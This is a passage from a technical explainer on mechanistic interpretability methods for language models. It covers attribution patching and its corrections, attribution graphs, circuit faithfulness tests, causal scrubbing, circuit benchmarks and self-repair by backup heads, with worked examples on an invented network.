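Zhang and Wang tested the one-step correction on models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1) with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Attribution patching was already accurate for most attention heads, with a median error of 4–7%, and the correction reduced this to about 1%. For neurons measured before their activation function, the correction reduced the median error from 33–35% to 12–16%.

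The estimates had larger errors for the most important heads. The table below shows the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The score is the log-probability of the right next token.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
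| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too slow |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Too slow |

On IOI, the five-step correction removed most of the error in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction doubled the error because the change in activation was too big for a single quadratic approximation.

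The remaining errors on factual recall are hard to explain by curvature alone. Integrated gradients with a separate path for each head should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but its error in Gemma is 40.6%. On Pythia's IOI task, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 35 raised the error from 17.3% to 18.5%. Something else may be contributing, perhaps numerical error or a mismatch between the estimated and exact interventions.

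Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network downstream of the component. Some earlier fixes adjusted for nonlinearity close to the component. In three models, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times the neuron's local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting with local curvature gave errors above 750%, much worse than no correction. The nonlinearity in the invented network is also downstream of the component, because A is linear and the kink is in B.

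To save computation, Zhang and Wang recommend screening all components with attribution patching, flagging those with a high reliability score, and correcting only the flagged ones. On GPT-2 small's IOI task, a threshold of 0.1 achieved 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation. One early head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

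On Pythia-410M, a flagging threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. The reliability score already contains the second-order term, so once an experimenter has the score, the one-step correction takes no extra computation. Flagging therefore saves work only if the fix is the multi-step correction or an exact patch. A component like A, with a reliability score of zero, would never be flagged for either fix.

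### When softmax redistributes attention

An attention head assigns an attention score to each token it can read, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. Edin and colleagues show that the softmax can make an influential attention score look unimportant.

In one example, an attention head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. If an experimenter removes the first token's score, softmax gives all the weight to the second token, and the output is still 1. If the experimenter removes only the second token's score, all the weight goes to the first, and the output is again 1. If the experimenter removes both scores, the weight goes to the third token and the output falls to 0.

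The gradient disappears for the same reason. Let aⱼ be the attention score of token j, sⱼ its weight, z the model's output and gⱼ the gradient of z with respect to sⱼ. Then

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where the sum runs over the other tokens. If every token with a substantial weight contributes equally, the differences gⱼ − gₖ are zero, and tokens with tiny weights add almost nothing. Raising one score gives its token more weight but takes the same amount from tokens with equivalent information.

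Edin and colleagues looked for this in the most important 1% of attention weights in seven language models. They counted a case when at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gradients. They found such cases in every input, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

Exact patching of one attention score also shows almost no effect, as it does for one input to an OR gate. Unlike the error for A, then, this error does not come from approximating patching poorly. Edin and colleagues therefore try to estimate the effect of changing several scores together. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), flattens the softmax weights during the backward pass so that the differences no longer cancel. It also holds the rescaling factors fixed and halves the gradient at multiplications, which corrects the double counting in the 360-point example.

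GIM outperformed the other gradient-based methods on average in a public benchmark for finding circuits. But when Zhang and Wang compared it with exact patching of single heads, GIM had larger errors than ordinary attribution patching on the five most important heads in 12 of 13 model-task pairs. We would expect this if GIM estimates a joint effect, because patching single heads measures individual effects. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice depends on the causal question, and that GIM assumes a disturbance always affects all the interacting scores.

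### Attribution graphs

Heads and neurons often do several unrelated things, so a ranking of them is hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead attribute effects to learned features, which more often correspond to a recognizable concept, such as a word or a sport. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs using only a few active features at a time. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

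Substituting these features for the MLPs gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. In an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, in a sample that excluded tokens the original predicted easily. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms for the differences between the transcoder's outputs and the real MLPs' outputs. They also fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The adjusted model then reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt.

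With these values fixed, features affect one another linearly:

contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, so the method extends direct logit attribution from the output to every earlier step. The result is an attribution graph, with active features as nodes and contributions as edges. The graphs are too large to read, so a pruning step removes about 90% of the nodes, which loses about 20% of the explained behavior.

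The error terms in an attribution graph have no inputs, so nobody can trace where they come from. The graph also holds attention patterns fixed, so it shows what information moves between tokens but not why it moves. An attribution graph for IOI would therefore miss the main effect of the S-Inhibition Heads. A graph for the invented network would miss the backup, because B is inactive on the clean prompt and has no node.

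The replacement can also match the original's output without using the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates one such failure in a small logical network whose mechanism was known. The transcoder turned a multi-step computation into a sum of single-step ones, and common penalties for using many features encouraged this. Evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary.

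Working with the original neurons avoids the reconstruction error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that about 200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on a grammatical agreement task. The paper uses RelP, which replaces nonlinear operations with linear approximations during the backward pass, so it needs one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients.

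### Testing a planned rhyme

All these methods are best used to rank candidates, which researchers can then test by intervening on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues did this when they studied rhyming in Claude 3.5 Haiku, treating each attribution graph as a hypothesis. In their main example, the model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". They used the graph to trace "rabbit" back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break.

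They then suppressed these features in the original model and activated a feature for "green". The final word changed when they did this at the line break, but not at the other tokens they tried. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so the plan influenced more than the last word. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" and "green", and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time.

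This is probably the closest real example of measuring how much of a model's output a planning circuit controls. But the 70% is a success rate for redirecting the output, not the share of ordinary rhyming that depends on planning. An injected feature could determine the last word even in a poem for which the model had planned nothing. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the others or the transcoder had missed the relevant features. So multiplying the two figures to get 35% would be a mistake. The effect also depends on the strength of the injection. In a separate experiment on synonyms and antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to raise features to six times their natural activation to change the answer.

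The poems are also a favorable case. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from that quarter.

A later study, *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), used natural activations instead of artificially strong ones and found much less evidence of planning. Ma and Rui tested models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families on rhyming couplets. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. The probes succeeded in all three families, and their predictions improved with model size. But patching those activations showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on them. In that model, control over the rhyme moved from the first line's rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30.

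This seems to conflict with the evidence of planning that Maar and colleagues found in 23 open models. The results may differ because Maar and colleagues added an amplified difference between two rhymes, whereas patching inserts a value the model produced on another prompt. A model could respond to the stronger intervention even if it normally takes the rhyme from the first line's last word.

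## Testing a whole explanation: faithfulness and causal scrubbing

Patching and attribution score each component or connection separately, and researchers use these scores to propose a circuit. They then have to test the circuit as a whole, because the components that score high may not be enough to reproduce the network's output, and several that score low may matter together.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

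Wang and colleagues set three criteria for their IOI circuit. Let F be the average logit difference on IOI sentences, K any set of components in the circuit, and v a single component outside K. "Without" means that the experimenter replaces those components with their average activations. Wang and colleagues did the same with every head outside the circuit.

- faithfulness gap = |F(model) − F(circuit)|
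- incompleteness for K = |F(model without K) − F(circuit without K)|
- minimality score of v = |F(circuit without K) − F(circuit without K and v)|

A good circuit has a small faithfulness gap and low incompleteness for every K. Each of its components should also have a high minimality score for at least one K.

The 26-head circuit scored 3.10 and the full model 3.56. The gap of 0.46 is 13% of the full score, which gives the published figure of 87%. Miller and colleagues later found that this figure is very sensitive to the details of the ablation. A large gap shows that the circuit lacks something it needs, but a small gap doesn't rule out duplicates elsewhere in the model or useless components inside the circuit. The whole model would have no gap if it were treated as the circuit, even if some of its components were useless.

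Testing for completeness reveals duplicates that a circuit leaves out. If a circuit includes only one of two identical inputs to an OR gate, removing that input stops the circuit from working, while the full model still works using the other. In the invented network, the circuit of A and C has a faithfulness gap of 0. But setting A to 0 leaves the network with 5 points and the circuit with 2, an incompleteness of 3. Adding B to the circuit eliminates this difference.

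B also shows why the minimality criterion lets K vary. Removing B from the intact circuit doesn't change the score, but once A is gone, removing B lowers it from 5 to 2.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small incompleteness scores, but a greedy search for the worst subsets found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full logit difference (the match with the other 87% is a coincidence). These subsets mixed heads from several classes in no obvious pattern. The circuit therefore fails the strict version of the criterion. Every head met a low bar for minimality, changing the score by at least 1% of the full logit difference for some K.

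They also built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. It did much worse on completeness when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, although the greedy search found similarly bad subsets for both circuits.

All three criteria concern which heads belong in the circuit, so the results would be the same even if Wang and colleagues had misunderstood what every head does. They did test their understanding in one way. If the model picks Mary because John's name occurs twice, repeating Mary's name as well should make it pick her less reliably. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model gave John a higher probability than Mary 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, that happened only 0.4% of the time. They acknowledge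 that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

### How causal scrubbing works

Causal scrubbing tests claims about what information each part of a network carries. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, introduced it in 2022 in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. A hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a simplified graph whose nodes are features a person can understand, and a map that assigns each of those nodes to a component of the network. Components the map leaves out are irrelevant under the hypothesis.

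In one causal scrubbing example, a network takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Under the hypothesis, one component checks the first number, another checks the second, and a third combines the results. If this is right, the first component's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. The third number should be able to take any value.

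To make many such swaps at once, the experimenter treats the network as a tree in which every path has its own copy of the prompt, as in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' path patching. Swapping one activation then amounts to changing all the copies upstream of it. The procedure is recursive:

1. Draw a reference prompt at random and keep its correct answer.
2. Start at the output. For each component that feeds it and matters under the hypothesis, draw a new prompt that agrees with the reference on the feature this component supposedly carries.
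3. For the components that don't matter, draw one prompt without any restriction and use their activations on it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the inputs of each important component, with its newly drawn prompt as the reference, until every path reaches the input.
5. Compute the output and measure the loss against the original reference's correct answer.

The experimenter averages the loss over many runs. Geiger and colleagues point out that this procedure intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit, which the faithfulness test leaves alone.

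Chan and colleagues grade a hypothesis by how much of the model's performance survives:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model's loss)

The baseline pairs the model's outputs with randomly shuffled correct answers. A hypothesis scores 100% if scrubbing doesn't worsen the model's performance, and 0% if the scrubbed model does no better than this baseline.

### Parentheses and repeated text

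Chan and colleagues first applied the method to a small transformer, with three layers of two heads each, that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and if, reading from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. Based on earlier work, they believed that two heads output whether the string met the first condition and a third head output whether it met the second.

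| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| None (shuffled answers) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| Three heads report the two tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Two of them also check that the first parenthesis opens | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, with details of how those two heads get their result | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same, with details for the third head instead | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
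| Both sets of details | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Correcting the hypothesis raised the score from 88% to 93%, but adding detail lowered it to 72%. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. This makes scores hard to compare across levels of detail. For example, the hypothesis that the output depends on the whole input in some unspecified way scores 100%, even though it doesn't explain how the network computes the output.

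The shuffled baseline also inflates these percentages. Shuffling the answers makes a confident model confidently wrong on many strings, which produces a much higher loss than giving uncertain predictions. An accuracy of 61% after shuffling implies that about 27% of the strings were balanced. A model that always gave "balanced" a probability of 27% would have a loss of about 0.58. With that as the baseline, the best hypothesis would recover 48% instead of 93%, and the most detailed one would recover −110% instead of 72%. Chan and colleagues chose the shuffled baseline because they wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses. They also warn that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses.

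In their second experiment, they studied induction, the copying of repeated sequences, in a two-layer model without MLPs. They scored only predictions after tokens where induction tends to help. The model's loss on these was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they gave the two induction heads a different passage than the rest of the model received. They used the difference, 0.053, as the denominator.

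An attention head selects positions by comparing a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, then copies values from the positions it selects. In the standard account of induction, the queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, and the keys depend only on the token before. Chan and colleagues tested these three claims separately. The claim about values recovered 90%, the claim about keys 79%, and the claim about queries 51%. Tested together, the three recovered only 35%.

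They then revised the account several times. Letting the queries and keys draw on the last three tokens, and allowing for where first-layer heads attend on average, raised the figure to 76%. Leaving four of the first-layer heads intact raised it to 91%, but left what those heads do largely unexplained. Replacing these four heads with simple rules about where they attend gave 86%. Adding a rule for places where one head usually behaves differently, such as after "a" or next to quotation marks, raised this to 89%.

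The 89% measures how much of the induction heads' contribution the explanation accounts for. That contribution is the 0.053 by which the loss rises when the heads don't receive the right input. The result doesn't show that the heads control 89% of the model's predictions, or even 89% of its copying.

### Scrubbing the invented network

Suppose half the prompts carry the signal, and the hypothesis is that only A matters. We want to explain the gap between the average scores on clean and corrupted prompts, which is 6 in the intact network. Scrubbing takes A's activation from a prompt with the same signal as the reference prompt, and takes B's and C's from any prompt.

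| Reference prompt | A | B | C, on average | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The gap falls from 6 to 4, so the hypothesis recovers 67%. B switches on only when the signal is present and A is low. This happens in an ablation, but scrubbing evaluates B on a complete natural prompt, where A is 4 whenever the signal is present. B therefore stays at 0.

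The hypothesis that A and C matter recovers 100% under causal scrubbing, although the same circuit failed the completeness test by 3 points. Scrubbing tests an explanation of what the intact network does on these prompts, and B contributes nothing to that behavior. Finding out what the network would do after damage requires the completeness test.

Scrubbing does catch a false claim about B. Suppose a researcher adds B to the hypothesis but thinks it responds only to the signal, not to A. Scrubbing then gives B the signal from a prompt that agrees with the reference and A's output from a random prompt. For clean references, half of the runs combine a signal of 1 with an A output of 0, which makes B output 3. The average clean score is 7.5, the corrupted score is still 0, and the hypothesis recovers 125%. A result of 125% counts against a hypothesis as much as a result of 75%.

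The 67% for "only A matters" equals A's direct share, but that match depends on how we measure success. If the loss is the squared difference from the score the intact network gives the reference prompt, scrubbing is off by 2 points half the time, for an average loss of 2. Shuffling is off by 6 points half the time, for an average loss of 18. The same hypothesis now recovers 1 − 2/18, or 89%.

### How a wrong explanation can pass

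Errors in an explanation can cancel. One version of the parenthesis hypothesis, in which the inputs to the third head carried only the result of the second test at each position, recovered 77%. Chan and colleagues then split each input into several parts and drew them from separate strings. A more specific hypothesis should score no better, but this one recovered 84%. The original inputs had also carried some evidence of imbalance that the hypothesis left out. Mixing parts from different strings diluted this evidence until it no longer caused errors.

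Chan and colleagues do not consider the 84% legitimate. They suggest adding a second player who tries to make the hypothesis fail and may require parts to come from the same string whenever the hypothesis allows it. Here, that requirement would bring the score back to 77%.

Errors can also cancel between prompts, because the method compares average losses. Chan and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that an explanation matching every individual output would have to explain the model's noise too. That seems reasonable for explaining a low average loss, but less so if the concern is a rare failure.

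Scrubbing can also miss a false account of how a component encodes information. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses an example from Scheurer and colleagues (2023). A component computes 1/x for a positive input x, but the explanation wrongly describes it as computing x. Any two inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, so the permitted swaps change nothing and the explanation gets a perfect score. The paper proposes stricter conditions that can distinguish the two functions if the researcher restricts how activations may translate into features, for example to linear functions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, ranks causal scrubbing as more permissive than tests that require a full causal abstraction. Chan and colleagues accept that passing isn't proof. They recommend that researchers also use an explanation to predict behavior on unfamiliar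 inputs or to construct prompts that cause the model to make mistakes, as Wang and colleagues did with the repeated name.

The result also depends on how the experimenter draws the replacement prompts. If two irrelevant components feed the same important one, the experimenter can use the same random prompt for both or separate ones. Separate prompts make the test more demanding, but they produce combinations of activations that no real prompt would. Chan and colleagues regard both as reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses, and think it useful that researchers must decide which hypothesis they mean when they use scrubbing.

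The choice of prompts matters for ordinary faithfulness tests too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports results for IOI circuits that a gradient-based search found in GPT-2. A circuit found on sentences about two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three people. A circuit found on the three-person sentences scored even lower on them, at −0.85, so the poor result on those sentences can't simply be due to testing a circuit on a different kind of sentence from the one used to find it.

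A more practical objection is the amount of computation required. The number of paths grows exponentially with the depth of the network, and each path needs part of a run, so Conmy and colleagues consider causal scrubbing impractical for even moderately complicated hypotheses. Their ACDC algorithm avoids the problem by testing only very simple hypotheses, in which a connection either matters completely or not at all, and all irrelevant activations come from the same second prompt. Chan and colleagues also used a less detailed explanation to keep the parenthesis experiment manageable, merging most of the network so that their first graph had only five parts.

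### Scoring circuits of every size

Methods for finding circuits are hard to compare because a larger circuit can usually reproduce more of the model's behavior. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, therefore tests each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. It computes faithfulness as the fraction of the score the circuit recovers, with 0 for the fully ablated model and 1 for the intact one.

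They also noticed that researchers use faithfulness for two different purposes. Some want the components that help the model do a task, and others want all the components that affect it, including harmful ones. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a fraction k of the connections, the benchmark has a separate measure for each purpose:

- circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk
- circuit–model distance (CMD) = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

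CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

The two measures can favor different methods. Give the invented network a fourth component, D, that always writes −2 on the clean prompt, so that the full score is 4. Suppose one method adds the components in the order A, C, B, D, and another in the order A, D, C, B. With zero as the replacement value and each component counting as a quarter of the network, the results are:

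| Order | Faithfulness after each addition | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D | 1, 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| A, D, C, B | 1, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The first method has the better CPR because it leaves the harmful component until last, and the second has the better CMD because its circuits stay closer to the real network.

In the benchmark's tests on four models, EAP-IG did best overall. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Exact patching of single connections achieved 0.02 there but a much worse 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues also tried the methods on a model they had trained to contain a known IOI circuit. The version of EAP-IG that varies activations ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time, compared with 44% for random scores and 28% for exact patching. They suggest that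 exact patching did poorly because it requires so much computation that they had to use fewer examples. They add that measuring connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together, a weakness that gradient-based methods share.

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a competition on this benchmark in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from three gradient-based methods and one that learns which connections to prune. This raised CPR on GPT-2's IOI task to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG. Nikankin and colleagues resampled the training examples and discarded connections whose estimated effect kept switching between helpful and harmful. Their CMD was usually close to the best earlier result,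 sometimes slightly better but more often slightly worse. It was 0.02 on GPT-2's IOI task and 0.01 on Qwen's, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, much worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits recovered 243% of the full model's score. They outperformed the model because they left out components that work against the right answer. CPR is useful for comparing methods, but it can't be the share of the behavior that a circuit controls.

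### Statistical tests of published circuits

A method can do well on a benchmark without producing circuits that meet any fixed standard. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set such standards and tested six circuits from earlier work against them. Three of their tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit scores higher than the full model on about half the prompts (between 40% and 60%) and lower on the rest.
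- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the remaining network's score has no statistical relationship to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any of the circuit's connections changes the score more than removing a connection from a random path that the experimenter has added.

Two of the circuits came from transformers that researchers had compiled from short programs, and both passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits passed none.

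Equivalence is an odd standard because it ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails, while the circuit from an earlier example, which scored 12 on one prompt and 0 on the other when the model scored 6 on both, would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no violation in the data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss one.

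They also compared the circuits with random ones, and here the published circuits did much better. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models also did more damage than removing the same number of connections from outside that circuit.

But the removal results depended on the replacement values. When these came from corrupted prompts, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating only the IOI or greater-than circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation. The experimenters warn against judging a circuit only by how much damage removing it does, especially with values from corrupted prompts, because dataset artifacts can affect the result.

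Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about half of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head in the IOI circuit matters, because Wang and colleagues tested whole heads and could first remove others to expose a head's contribution. Shi and colleagues tested single connections with the rest of the circuit in place.

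## Backup circuits and self-repair

Some components have a visible effect only after an experimenter removes others. This makes circuits harder to find. It also means that ablating a circuit can understate its effect in the intact network, because later components may compensate for part of the loss.

In the invented network, setting A to 0 removes the 4 points that A writes. B then adds 3, so the score falls by only 1. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the difference self-repair:

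self-repair = change in score − change in the component's direct effect = −1 − (−4) = +3

In the paper's example, an attention head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair can also be negative for a helpful head, which means that later components did worse without it. The paper calls this downstream breakage and treats it separately.

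B is harder to find than the gap it leaves, because every test that changes one component at a time gives B a share of 0%.

| Removed | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 |
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 4 |

Removing B costs nothing while A is present and 3 points once A is gone.

### Eight spare heads and a many-headed model

Wang and colleagues discovered the first well-known case by accident. They had identified three Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit and knocked out all three to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their path-patching search with those heads still knocked out, found new heads writing the correct name to the output, and called the eight strongest Backup Name Mover Heads.

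Before the knockout, four of these eight heads behaved much like the Name Movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, one favored the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. So "backup" describes what the heads do after the knockout, which isn't necessarily their main function.

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its values from 15 other prompts, then compared the drop in the logit of the model's top token with the layer's direct contribution to that logit. Replacing a layer's output also changes the input to later layers, so they expected the drop to be at least as large as the lost contribution, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

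In one example, after attention layer 18 was ablated, attention layer 20 began writing more toward the same token. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Several later MLPs had been lowering the logit of the top token, and they lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, close to the 75% that B restores in the invented network.

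The balance between the responses shifts with depth. The lost contribution predicted the response best at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. But almost all of the response at that layer came from MLPs no longer lowering the token's score, rather than from attention layers taking over.

There is no settled explanation for why trained networks self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training and so favors networks with backup components. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary, although it could still contribute in GPT-2. They conjecture that training updates sometimes break a component, which would make backups useful during training even if they are useless afterward.

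Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers each refine an estimate of the answer, so a later head can do what an earlier one didn't. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read, the backup heads started to copy names. However, they also mention anecdotal evidence against this idea, which is that heads that track the previous token or continue repeated sequences don't seem to be repaired.

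### Erasing is not backing up

The two responses in Chinchilla affect A's share differently. We can illustrate the difference by replacing B in the invented network with an eraser, E = −¾A, which cancels three quarters of whatever A writes. The score on the clean prompt is then 4 − 3 + 2 = 3.

| | With backup B | With eraser E |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the intact network | 6 | 3 |
| Score without A | 5 | 2 |
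| Change in A's direct effect | −4 | −4 |
| Self-repair | +3 | +3 |
| Total effect of removing A | −1 | −1 |
| What B or E writes in the intact network | 0 | −3 |
| Score without B or E | 6 | 6 |

The decomposition is the same in both networks, but the ablation is misleading only in the one with the backup. There, A supplies 4 of the 6 points, and the 1-point loss understates this. In the network with the eraser, only 1 of A's 4 points reaches the output even before the ablation, so a loss of 1 is about right and the direct effect exaggerates A's role. Rushing and Nanda count both cases as self-repair in their formula and call the second anti-erasure.

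An eraser is also easier to find, because removing E from the intact network raises the score from 3 to 6, whereas removing B doesn't change it.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines head 10.7 in GPT-2 small (head 7 in layer 10), which Wang and colleagues had listed as a Negative Name Mover. When earlier components favor a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit, a behavior called copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its direct effect on the output on ordinary web text, measured by KL divergence.

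In the IOI task, the Name Movers raise the logit of "Mary" and head 10.7 pushes it back down. If an experimenter ablates the Name Movers, there is much less to push down. McDougall and colleagues measured how far each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose after such an ablation, then divided by the total rise:

share of self-repair = (contribution after − contribution before) / sum of the same difference over all later heads

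The two negative heads accounted for 39%. The backup heads responded by a different mechanism. They attend less to a name while the Name Movers are copying it. When the Name Movers are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves. Removing only the part of the Name Movers' output that directly raises the model's score for "Mary" hardly affected most backup heads, so something else in that output must control them.

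Negative heads can also back each other up. If head 10.7 is missing, the copied word is still unsuppressed when it reaches the other negative head, 11.10, which then suppresses it more strongly.

### Repair that comes from dividing by a smaller number

The early evidence came from narrow tasks or from ablating whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on up to a million tokens of ordinary text, in models from several families. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. Self-repair followed the ablation of many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete.

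Self-repair was also very noisy. Ablating the same head led to almost no repair on some tokens but raised the correct token's logit on others, so an average repair of 70% would describe few individual predictions. The researchers doubted that one simple mechanism could explain such uneven results.

Part of the repair came from the final rescaling factor σ, which grows with the length of the vector it divides. Ablating a head that points the same way as the other components shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, σ′, and everything that remains gets bigger:

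change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × original logit + (σ/σ′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, without any backup component.

For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They had to cap each token's value between 0% and 100% to get this figure, and elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a share of self-repair, which would be a different quantity. They call the figure directional, and I would use it only as a sign that the effect is large enough to matter.

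Individual neurons account for much of the MLPs' part in the repair. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the last layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Such neurons were often erasers, meaning that they lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. But which neurons respond depends on the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. A few top neurons can also contribute more than 100% of the total repair, because many other neurons make small changes that partly offset their contribution.

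### Turning a component down by degrees

Every experiment so far compares the intact network with one that has a component removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that relying on this single comparison has made self-repair look more mysterious than it is. On their account, the compensating components already oppose the removed one in the intact network, and ablation merely ends that opposition. They tested this by gradually varying a component's signal.

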